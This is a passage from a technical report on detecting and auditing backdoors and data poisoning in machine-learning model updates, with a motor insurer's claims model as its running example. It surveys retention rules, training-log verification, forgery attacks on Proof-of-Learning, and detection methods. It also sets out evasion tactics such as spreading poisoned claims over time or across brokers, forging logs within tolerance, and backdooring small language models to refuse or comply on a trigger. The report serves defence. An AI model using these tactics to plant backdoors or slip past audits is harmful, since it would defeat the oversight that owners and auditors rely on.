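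A further control, STIG Viewer's *Retention of Previous Configurations*, lists what an organisation should keep so that it can roll back, including software, configuration files and documentation. The list doesn't mention trained models, so the owner would have to decide that a model file counts. The owner also chooses how many previous versions to keep. If the model is updated nightly, V1 disappears at the first update after the removal when the owner keeps one previous version, and lasts a month when the owner keeps thirty. An attacker who can trigger extra updates, for instance by sending more deletion requests, could push V1 out sooner. Setting the retention period in months instead would prevent that.

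Storage costs explain some of the reluctance to keep more versions. A year of nightly versions of a 5 MB tree ensemble takes up less than 2 GB. A language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB per version and about 51 TB for the year.

The EU AI Act sets longer periods, but for documents. *Article 18*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text now in force, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. Under Annex IV, in the European Commission's copy, this documentation includes a description of relevant changes made to the system through its lifecycle. A sentence such as "monthly retraining on new claims" might satisfy this, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about forty of those claims. Smaller companies may use a simplified form of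 the documentation.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they operate. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the minimum retention period as six months. Those logs could help an auditor find decisions that V1 made, but six months is short. If SolarWinds had deleted its logs after six months, on 12 December 2020 it would have had none from before mid-June, and so almost none from the period when the attackers were inserting the backdoor.

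These duties do not yet apply, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The motor insurer may never come under them, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not the handling of motor claims.

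US medical-device rules deal more directly with repeated updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers get a plan for future changes authorised in advance and then make those changes without a new submission. The plan has three parts, which Innolitics reproduces from the FDA's text: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The final guidance adds a section on version control and maintenance that the 2023 draft lacked, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

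A good plan could commit the manufacturer to storing every version. But retraining on new data is a typical planned modification, and a poisoned update that passes the plan's tests would go into use without the FDA examining it.

Guidance for US banks has become less specific. The 2011 text, as published by the OCC (2011), a federal bank regulator, called for controls on model code so that only approved parties could alter it and "all changes are logged and can be audited". It also said banks should keep information about recently retired models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions an inventory of models under development or in use and "adequate documentation", but it does not mention retired models or a log of code changes. It sets no enforceable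 requirements. It excludes generative and agentic AI but would still cover a bank's fraud classifier.

Two technical schemes produce stronger evidence than any of these documents. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, calculates a hash for each file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Anyone with the model can then check who signed it and whether a file has changed since. The signature doesn't show how the model was made, and an insurer that unknowingly signs V1 gives the backdoored model a valid signature, as SolarWinds did with Orion. But if the insurer chooses to record the signature in a public append-only log, evidence that V1 existed will survive even if the insurer deletes the file.

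SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the build itself. The build system issues a statement, called provenance, of what it built, from which inputs and by what process. The first of SLSA's three build levels requires only that this statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is building. An owner who treats training as a build can list the data hashes among the inputs, although SLSA does not require a complete list. The scheme also relies on the build service being secure, so malware like SUNSPOT that controlled the service could produce a false statement with a genuine signature.

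| Rule or standard | Log of changes | V1 | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Yes, for a period the owner chooses | If the owner counts models as configuration and keeps enough versions | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A description of relevant changes, for 10 years | No | No |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, for changes under the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
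| US bank guidance, 2026 | Not specifically | No | No |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | No | Its hashes only | No |
| SLSA | A signed statement for each build | Its hash only | Their hashes at most |

An insurer that wants to be able to investigate a temporary backdoor will therefore have to set its own retention rules. In the SolarWinds case, almost ten months passed between the first insertion of the backdoor and its discovery, which suggests keeping versions and logs for at least a year.

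### When the law requires deletion

Keeping V1 is mostly a matter of cost, but keeping the deleted records may be illegal, because a valid erasure request under the GDPR also covers any copy the insurer wanted to keep for an auditor. The AI Act doesn't change this. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text, which leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two articles. Under one of them, providers who use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

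The GDPR lets organisations keep data they need to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. An insurer that already suspects fraud could probably rely on the second exception. But a temporary backdoor works because nobody suspects anything when the deletion request arrives, and a general wish to help future auditors is a much weaker ground for refusing the request. Nobody has a right to have the forty invented claims erased, because they describe no real customer, but the insurer doesn't know they are invented.

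The insurer can, however, examine the records before it deletes them. Under the GDPR, the insurer normally has up to a month to act on a request. In that time, it can produce V2, run V1 and V2 on the same set of claims and store the differences in their decisions. It can keep those results in the log after deleting the records, provided the results don't identify anyone.

The insurer can also keep hashes of the deleted records, but ordinary hashes protect privacy less than they seem to. If a record contained only the weekday, the car's age and the deductible, with 7 weekdays, 30 possible ages and 10 deductibles, there would be 2,100 combinations. A computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the match. Real claims have more fields, but someone who knows most of them can guess the rest. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, and the insurer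 can give the key to an outside party. The hash may still count as personal data while the key exists. It only lets the auditor confirm that a record from another source, such as a broker's files, is one the insurer deleted, and it can't reveal the trigger.

A summary of each group of deletions would reveal more. If the insurer logs the values that all the deleted records share, an entry might read "40 claims, all filed on a Sunday, all for seven-year-old cars, all with a deductible of 400, all labelled legitimate". That describes the trigger without naming anyone, but it works only for groups, because a summary of a single record would reproduce that record. An attacker could defeat a nightly summary by spreading forty deletion requests over forty nights, but not a summary that covers several months. To produce the longer summary, the insurer has to keep running counts of combinations of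 values and decide in advance which combinations to count.

Another option is to encrypt the deleted records, give the key to an outside party and destroy the key on a fixed date. This preserves the most evidence, but encrypted personal data are still personal data, so the insurer needs a legal ground to keep them until then.

Keeping V1 can raise the same objection. The customer asked for their data to stop influencing the model, and a stored copy of V1 still contains that influence. The insurer can reduce the problem by taking V1 out of service and restricting access to auditors. If it has to delete V1 as well, it can first record V1's answers to a large fixed set of test claims. Those answers will expose the backdoor only if some of the test claims contain the trigger, and the insurer has to choose the claims before it knows what the trigger is.

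## Checking the record against the model

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one, so the auditor also has to check whether the logged data produced V1. The auditor does this by repeating the update from V0 with the logged data and settings, then comparing the result with the stored V1.

This requires V0, V1 and the records themselves, because nobody can train a model on hashes. If the insurer has to erase records after a deletion request, it should first repeat the update that added them.

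### Repeating one training step

If $\theta_t$ stands for a neural network's weights before a training step, $B_t$ for the step's batch of records and $\ell$ for the loss (a measure of the model's error on a record), the simplest kind of step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step moves the weights the other way, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The auditor computes the same step from the logged batch, obtains $\hat\theta_{t+1}$, and accepts the log entry if

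$$\lVert \hat\theta_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1} \rVert_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

One update may take a thousand such steps. If the owner saved checkpoints (copies of the weights part-way through), the auditor can start each repeat from one of them, which keeps small errors from building up. With only V0 and V1, the auditor has to repeat all thousand steps in a row and allow for a larger difference at the end.

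### Why honest repeats differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide each calculation among thousands of threads, and different GPU models divide it differently (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). Results can vary even on a single GPU, because the software often runs quick speed tests first and picks whichever routine is fastest at that moment.

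Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large these differences are. They repeated logged steps ten times and recorded the largest distance. For a small digit classifier with 61,706 weights, the results were:

| Setting | Same GPU model | Different GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tests on (the usual setting) | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
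| Speed tests off | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

An auditor with the original hardware and software can therefore require an exact match. On other hardware, some error is unavoidable. The error was larger in number formats with fewer digits, up to about $6 \times 10^{-4}$ for an image classifier trained in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.

Srivastava and colleagues found that training on the same data in a different order changed the weights much more than switching GPUs did.

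### What fits inside the tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the usual advice, which is to set the tolerance above the largest error from honest training but far below the distance between two independent training runs. An auditor who sets it too low will accuse honest people. For example, a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ suits the auditor's own GPU in the table, but a log of honest training on the other GPU would fail.

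A generous tolerance can let a false log pass. Replacing one record in a batch changes the step by $\eta/|B|$ times the difference between the two records' gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, a batch of 100 and a gradient difference of 1, the swap shifts the weights by $10^{-4}$. That is a hundred times the largest error in the table, so the auditor would notice it. But for the bfloat16 classifier, the same shift is well within the error that occurs even when the log is accurate, so the swap could pass as noise.

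Suliman and colleagues found that swaps were hardest to hide when the model's loss on the replaced record was high. This should help the auditor, because a claim that contradicts what V0 has learned will have a high loss when the model first trains on it. Poisoned records with correct labels, like those of Song and colleagues, may be easier to hide.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) formalizes this check so that a model's owner can prove they did the work of training it. The owner keeps the checkpoints, batches and settings, and a verifier chooses which steps to recompute. Recomputing only some steps takes less compute but is likely to miss cheating confined to a few steps. If an attacker falsified 100 of 1,000 steps, ten random checks would catch at least one with a probability of about 65%, but if the attacker falsified only one step, the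 probability would be 1%. A nightly update is often short enough for the auditor to recompute every step.

Other researchers soon found ways to fool the scheme. In one attack, which Suliman and colleagues recount, the attacker invents a chain of checkpoints that ends at the desired model, with neighbours closer together than the tolerance. The attacker then adds noise to public data until the gradients are almost zero. Each recomputed step barely changes the model, so the result falls within the tolerance of the next invented checkpoint. Reporting a tiny learning rate has the same effect with any data. An insider could use either method to connect V0 to V1 with a long series of false steps that pass the check. Both methods require knowing the tolerance in advance, and a learning rate near zero should look suspicious.

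Dividing the error by the distance the weights moved closes most of this gap. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a test of this kind. Repeating honestly reported training gives a score close to 0. In the attack with invented checkpoints, the recomputed weights barely move while the reported ones do, which gives a score close to 2.

Choi and colleagues wanted to establish which data produced a model, a goal they called Proof-of-Training-Data. Repeating the training would take too much compute for large models, so they looked for signs that take less compute to check. They found that a language model does unusually well on data it has just seen, compared with fresh data, and that this advantage fades over later steps. A verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the log assigns to it. Testing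 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. The test worked on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published models of up to one billion.

Choi and colleagues' check of training logs exposed logs that joined two training runs, and logs that claimed more data than the trainer had used. It did not detect extra data that the trainer had left out of the log, since the verifier cannot test data it doesn't know about. Repeating the training for the affected segment did reveal the addition, even when the extra data made up only 5% of the segment. But the verifier has to know which segment to repeat, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

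### Proof-of-Training-Steps

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) address backdoors directly with a scheme called Proof-of-Training-Steps. The auditor checks each training step as soon as the trainer finishes it. To save time, the auditor recomputes only the last layers of the language model, starting with the one that turns the model's internal values into scores for the next word.

For a single step, the auditor can recompute only the last layers without losing accuracy in them, because training computes gradients from the last layer backwards. Over several steps this works less well, because the auditor's earlier layers stay frozen while the trainer's keep changing. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, detection got worse as the auditor went from one step to four.

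The team fine-tuned four small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned between 10% and 75% of a batch. One attack made the model refuse legitimate requests when the trigger appeared, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. In each case the trainer claimed to have used a clean batch. The table gives average refusal rates for the first attack, with and without the trigger.

| Model | 10% poisoned: with trigger | without | 25% poisoned: with trigger | without |
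|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.4% | 7.7% | 88.1% | 32.0% |
| Falcon3-1B | 42.7% | 11.3% | 69.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.5% | 8.7% | 84.1% | 46.4% |

With 25% of the batch poisoned, most of these backdoors would be easy to notice, because the models also refused many requests without the trigger. The second attack hardly produced a backdoor. With 75% of the batch poisoned, Llama complied with 58.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 56.5% of those that didn't.

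Seddik and colleagues report the distance between the attacker's weights and the auditor's, divided by the distance between an honest trainer's weights and the auditor's. They do not report detection rates or false alarms. With only the last layer recomputed, this ratio rose clearly at 10% poisoning in three of the models. In Llama, it rose only at 50%, although Llama was the easiest model to backdoor at 10%. Recomputing up to five more layers improved detection in Llama and the other models. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance grew to more than three times that of a single poisoned step.

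In the best case, a check took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step would add about a third to the training time. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method does not suit LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the last layer unchanged.

For the motor insurer, the main doubt is the amount of poison. In these experiments it made up ten per cent of a batch, but forty poisoned claims spread over a month's data might put only one in a batch of several hundred. The experiments don't show that the method would detect so few.

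### Making repeats exact

The best way to stop an attacker from exploiting the tolerance is to remove it. Srivastava and colleagues did so by training with extra digits and rounding after each intermediate calculation. Two GPUs' results occasionally fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical weights on three GPU models for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step.

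A dishonest trainer could try to choose the rounding directions to suit themselves. But the auditor follows the log only where its own result is close to a rounding boundary, which happened about 20 to 25 times per step. The trainer could therefore choose only among slightly different versions of the honestly trained model, and Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to insert a chosen backdoor.

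Later systems fix the order of the additions instead. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that gives identical results on different hardware and slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used the same library to train a language model so that anyone can re-run and check any training step, even on a laptop processor. The data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public. The central matrix multiplications ran several times slower than in ordinary training.

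How much exact repetition slows training depends heavily on the method. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, but reports that it can cut the speed of attention, a key operation, by up to 37.9%. *CertiSum* (2026) gets identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs using 4-bit numbers, often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. The insurer's network is tiny by comparison, so repeating its training exactly should be practical now.

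### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

To repeat an update, an auditor must see the data and the model. An owner who won't share them can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. In the protocol of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary GPU trains the model while the protected part recomputes a random selection of steps. The protected part also adds up the small deviations that the tolerance allows, and does not certify the model if the total grows too large. That would stop an attacker from hiding a backdoor in many small deviations. But the signature relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose the guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU.

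A zero-knowledge proof avoids that dependence on the chip. It is cryptographic evidence that a calculation followed the stated rules, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Kaizen, a system that proves the training of an image classifier, takes about 15 minutes per step according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and 22 according to Srivastava and colleagues. At 15 minutes per step, a thousand-step update would take more than ten days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cuts the time per step to 17 to 31 seconds by proving only LoRA training, and a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

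Liang and colleagues' system works on models of 13 billion parameters, but it proves only how a model scores on test data, not how it was trained. The owner commits to the model's weights with something similar to a hash before the auditor chooses the test inputs. If the insurer still had V1, it could use such a proof to answer questions about V1 without handing it over.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Does it check the training? |
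|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test, Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training | Partly |
| Last layers repeated, Seddik and colleagues | 1.5 billion | A third of a training step at best | Yes, for the steps checked |
| Exact repeat with logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Auditing takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training | Yes |
| Exact repeat in fixed order, *OPEN-1B* | 1 billion | Matrix multiplications several times slower | Yes |
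| Zero-knowledge proof, Kaizen | 10 million | 15 to 22 minutes per step | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | No, only the finished model |

### Different data, same weights

Even a successful repeat leaves a logical gap. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) points out that if two datasets can lead to the same weights, the weights cannot show which one the owner used. The paper considers an owner who falsely claims to have deleted a person's data, but the argument applies equally to an insider who wants to hide the forty claims. The insider would keep V1 as it is and search for innocent claims that produce the same training steps.

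Their attack assembles many random batches from the remaining records, computes the step that each would produce, and keeps the closest match. They also proved that, for datasets drawn from the same source, such a match becomes almost certain as the batches grow without limit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) used forged logs of this kind to deny that a model had trained on a particular record.

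When Suliman and colleagues forged whole batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones in 32-bit and 16-bit training, and at least 100 times larger in bfloat16. Replacing one record in a hundred was harder to detect, because in bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger than honest noise. But each record returns on every pass through the data, so the forger has to replace it successfully each time, and the size of the error varied widely during training.

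An exact forgery would defeat even an auditor who allows no error. Suliman and colleagues proved that exact forgery is impossible for a fully connected network trained on one record at a time. With larger batches, exact solutions can exist, but the ones they constructed were not valid data, and those for images contained impossible pixel values. Someone forging insurance claims would face a similar problem, because fields such as a car's number of previous owners must be whole numbers. It is still unknown whether valid exact forgeries can be found efficiently.

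Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated how rare suitable replacements are. Under their assumptions, the set of records whose gradient lies within $\epsilon$ of the target has a volume that shrinks in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a record and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression $r$ is 2. With 20 values per record, making the tolerance ten times stricter would therefore make the set a billion times smaller. They conclude that forged records would have to be unusual enough for statistical tests to flag them. But the result concerns records drawn at random, and a forger searches deliberately, so rarity alone doesn't make forgery impossible.

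Committing to the data before training makes forgery harder still. Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed for training from the hashes of all the records, and the seed determines the order of the data. If an insider later swaps a single claim, the seed and the whole order change, and the logged steps no longer lead to V1. The owner calculates a new seed for each update.

This protection is weaker for very small updates. If all the new claims fit into one batch, their order barely affects the result. The insider also knows V0 before committing to anything, so they can compute the first step's gradients in advance. For such updates, the insurer should send the hashes to an outside party before training starts, and the auditor should insist on an exact repeat. The insider would then need a valid exact forgery ready before training, and nobody has yet shown how to make one for a realistic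 network.

### Why trees are easier to repeat

Tree ensembles avoid most rounding problems. A repeat of the update has to choose the same splits, and rounding can change a split only when two candidates nearly tie. In the ten-claim example, the split by car's age scored 2.67 against 1.61, so an error in the seventh digit could not change the choice. The leaf values may still differ in their last digits, but the owner can prevent that too by running the update on one processor in a fixed order. To repeat an update made with the method of Lin and colleagues, the auditor also needs the logged random seed.

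However, the objection of Thudi and colleagues is stronger for trees, because a tree uses only which side of each cut point a value falls on. If no candidate cut lies between 5,200 and 5,300, a claim for either amount produces the same model, so an insider can freely alter logged claims within that range. This would disguise which claims the insurer used but preserve the pattern behind the backdoor, since each altered claim keeps its label and stays on the same side of every cut. Hashes sent to an outside party before the update would reveal the alteration.

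None of these checks will raise an alarm if the insider never falsified the log. Suppose the forty claims arrived through a dishonest broker, and the insurer logged them, approved them and trained on them as usual. The auditor's repeat of the training will then match V1 to the last digit. This match confirms that the insurer trained V1 on those forty claims, but the auditor can learn whether they were harmless only by examining them.

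## Examining the data that were added and deleted

The dishonest broker's forty claims are somewhere among the 12,000 that the insurer added in March. The log is accurate, and the auditor has V0, V1 and all the records, but still has to work out which claims, if any, gave V1 a backdoor. The simplest checks use only the claims themselves. Checks that measure the claims' effect on the model take more computation.

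### Counting combinations

The auditor can start by comparing the March claims with those of earlier months. Suppose Sunday claims for seven-year-old cars with a deductible of 400 averaged 2.4 a month over the past two years, and March has 42.

The auditor doesn't know which combination to look for, so must count all of them. A form with 20 fields offers 1,140 ways to choose three. If each choice allows 2,100 combinations, as weekday, car age and deductible did in the earlier example, there are about 2.4 million to check. If claims arrive independently, a combination that averages 2.4 claims a month reaches 13 about once in 650,000 months. With 2.4 million combinations, the auditor should expect three or four equally unlikely counts every month. A count of 42 is far less likely to occur by chance, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a hailstorm on a Sunday or a new policy with a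 deductible of 400.

The labels provide little evidence here. If 90% of all claims are legitimate, forty ordinary claims would all be legitimate about 1.5% of the time. It is more useful to score the new claims with V0 and look for combinations where its predictions often differ from the labels.

An attacker can make the count less conspicuous by spreading the forty claims over a year. That adds three or four a month, for a total of about six, and about one clean month in 28 reaches that total. But over the whole year the combination appears about 69 times instead of the expected 29, which would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. The auditor should therefore repeat the count over longer periods.

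### Grouping records by their activations

Counting works when the trigger consists of a few field values, but it is of little use for images or free text. Spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead use a network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute for each record.

For spectral signatures, the auditor collects the activations $a_i$ of all records with the same label, subtracts their average $\bar a$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each record then gets the score

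$$s_i = \langle a_i - \bar a,\; v\rangle^2 ,$$

which is high for records that lie far out in that direction. A shared trigger tends to shift activations the same way, so the poisoned records often have the highest scores. Activation clustering splits each label's records into two groups and flags the smaller one if it is small enough.

Both methods need a network that has learned from the suspect records, so the auditor should use V1 rather than V2. If V1 is gone, the auditor can train a substitute on the logged data. The procedure in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) starts by training a model on the suspect dataset anyway.

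In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs. The trigger was a small white square, and the poisoned images had false labels. In the table, the spectral result is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The clustering result is the share of poisoned images the method flagged.

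| Images | Poisoned share | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 89.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 81.1% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 54.5% | 0% |

Clustering and spectral signatures both failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Clustering probably failed because it flags a group only if the group makes up 35% or less of a label's records. Without a limit, it would flag a group under every label, because it always splits each label's records in two. If the target label has a share $q$ of the data and the attacker adds a share $p$, the poisoned images make up $p/(q+p)$ of that label's records, which here is 0.1/0.2, or half. Tamang has no explanation for the failure of spectral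 signatures.

The methods can also raise false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged nothing in three runs but about 3% of the images in the other two. At that rate, the auditor would have to check 360 clean March claims. Accepting only the records that both methods flag, to avoid false alarms, can miss poisoned records. In one X-ray run, it cut the share of poisoned images caught from 100% to 61.7%, even though clustering alone had raised no false alarms.

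The forty claims make up 0.33% of the March data, less than any share Tamang tested. On tabular data, Tajalli and colleagues found that spectral signatures missed their poisoned records in more than 75% of cases, and that lower poisoning rates were harder to detect. A tree ensemble has no activations. The auditor could instead group claims by the leaves they land in, but none of these experiments tested that.

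### Estimating each record's influence

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if the owner added or removed one training record, without retraining the model (*IF-GUIDE* (2025) gives this definition). For a training record $z$ and an output $q$ that the auditor wants to explain, the estimate is

$$I(z,q) = \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(q).$$

The two gradients show how the model's parameters would have to change to fit $z$ and $q$. If they point the same way, training on $z$ made $q$ more likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It is too large to compute exactly for big networks, so researchers approximate it.

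Ideally, the auditor would choose a fraudulent claim that V1 paid as $q$, but they may not know of one yet. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which looks for poison in text-summarisation data, uses ordinary documents instead. It trains the model on the suspect data, averages each record's influence over 1,000 clean documents, and passes the most influential 20% to a second filter that examines their meaning. Keeping 20% of the March claims would leave 2,400 to examine.

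This may work less well for a backdoor. The poison in that paper altered summaries of ordinary documents, whereas a backdoor is designed not to change the model's outputs on ordinary inputs. The forty claims could therefore have little influence on clean test claims and fall outside the top 20%.

### Training with and without the suspects

The most direct test is to repeat the March update from V0 without a suspect group of claims and compare the result with V1. The comparison needs test claims that contain the trigger. If counting has identified a candidate, the auditor can write "Sunday, seven years old, deductible 400" into 200 claims known to be fraudulent. Suppose V1 pays 196 of them, and the model trained without the suspect claims pays 12. The auditor then knows that the suspect claims caused V1 to pay fraudulent claims with that combination, though an innocent cluster of claims could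 have the same effect.

If the auditor has no candidate, they can retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one broker's claims each time. If each run takes ten seconds on a small tree ensemble, testing 200 brokers takes about half an hour. For a large neural network, only a few runs are practical. All runs should use the same random seed, so that chance differences in training don't hide the effect of leaving out a broker's claims.

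If two brokers each sent forty poisoned claims, either set might be enough to give V1 its backdoor, so leaving out one set at a time could miss it. The auditor can also train V0 on one set alone, but that could miss an attack that needs both. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting a fixed set of poisoned examples with clean data can strengthen their effect, so the suspect claims may have less effect alone than they had among the other March claims.

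### Linking additions with later deletions

These checks would work just as well on a permanent backdoor. A temporary one leaves another clue, because someone also had to remove the poisoned records or their influence. The auditor can look for similar records that came from the same contributor and were deleted soon after they were added.

Many innocent contributors also add records and later delete them. Suppose 200 brokers send the insurer 144,000 claims in a year, and customers have 600 of those deleted for ordinary reasons. The dishonest broker has the forty invented claims deleted as well. If the ordinary requests fall evenly, each broker has three on average, and about 95% have at least one. In practice some brokers have many more, perhaps because they closed or sent duplicates. With invented but plausible figures, the search might narrow like this:

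| Condition | Innocent brokers who meet it |
|---|---|
| At least one claim added and later deleted | 190 |
| At least 20 claims deleted within 90 days of arrival | 8 |
| Most of those claims also share a rare combination | 1 |

The last innocent broker might have insured a company's fleet of identical cars and then lost the contract. This broker and the dishonest one both meet all three conditions, so the auditor in this example has two suspects.

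In most years, however, there is no attack. Suppose the check wrongly singles out one broker a year, an attack happens once in fifty years, and the check catches 90% of attacks. The share of flagged brokers who are dishonest is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 1} \approx 1.8\% .$$

The auditor should therefore not accuse anyone on this evidence. The auditor could next train the model with and without each flagged broker's claims. If that test gives a false positive for one innocent broker in fifty, the share of brokers testing positive who are guilty rises to about 47%.

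An attacker could avoid the link by sending the forty claims through forty brokers. The claims would still resemble each other, and they are much easier to spot among the deletions than among the additions. The combination accounts for about 69 of the year's added claims, against an expected 29. Among the deleted claims it accounts for 40, against an expected 0.12. The auditor can rank combinations by

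$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of deleted claims with the combination}}{\text{share of added claims with the combination}} .$$

The trigger has a lift of about 130, compared with around 1 for an ordinary combination. But a combination that occurs in only one added claim has a lift of 225 if the insurer later deletes that claim, so the auditor should ignore combinations with only a few deletions.

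A deletion can also activate a dormant backdoor, as Zhao and colleagues showed, and an attacker might delete honest records that contradict what they want the model to learn. An auditor who finds a suspicious group of deletions should therefore test V2 as well as V1 for the pattern. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists poisoning by deletion as an area for further research.

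### Poisoned records that stay in the store

The attacker may not need to delete every poisoned record. In the attack of Song and colleagues, the deletion request covers only some of the poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, they report a poisoning rate of 5% and delete 250 images. If the 5% refers to the whole training set of 50,000 images, the attacker poisoned 2,500 images, and 2,250 of them remain in the data store after the model looks clean.

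Neither the published paper nor its extended version specifies what the 5% is a share of, and other papers define the rate in different ways. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) defines it as a share of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so by that definition the attacker poisoned only 250 images and deleted all of them. One sentence in the extended version could support this reading, because it mentions using the same set of images for poisoning and unlearning.

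Another experiment by Song and colleagues supports the larger number. They tested a rate of 0.5%, which is 250 images if it refers to the whole training set but only 25 if it refers to one class. They report removing 250 images in each unlearning operation, and 25 poisoned images would be too few for that. Unless they changed the number removed for that test, the rate must refer to the whole set.

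About 90% of the poisoned images therefore probably stayed in the store, though this is an inference. Retraining on that store might restore the backdoor. The remaining poisoned images would make up about 4.5% of the data, and in the same experiments the attack succeeded 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 3% and more often at 5%. Song and colleagues did not test retraining after the deletion.

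If this happened to the insurer, the next full retraining would restore the backdoor without any new poisoned claims, and the log would show only routine maintenance. Before retraining, the auditor should search the store for records that resemble the deleted ones. Any that remain are also evidence of what V1 learned.

Deleting only a tenth of the records makes the attack harder to find through deletions. If the broker has four of the forty claims deleted, the combination appears four times among the deletions, where the auditor expects 0.12. With 2.4 million combinations to check, about 19 others would have equally surprising counts by chance.

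Partial deletion may work less well on trees updated in place, because the remaining claims still count in the stored sums. It can still succeed when there was barely enough poison to change a split. In the earlier ten-claim example, deleting one of the two poisoned claims restored the original split. The other stayed in the data, so the attacker would need only one new claim to bring the backdoor back.

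### Poison that looks harmless

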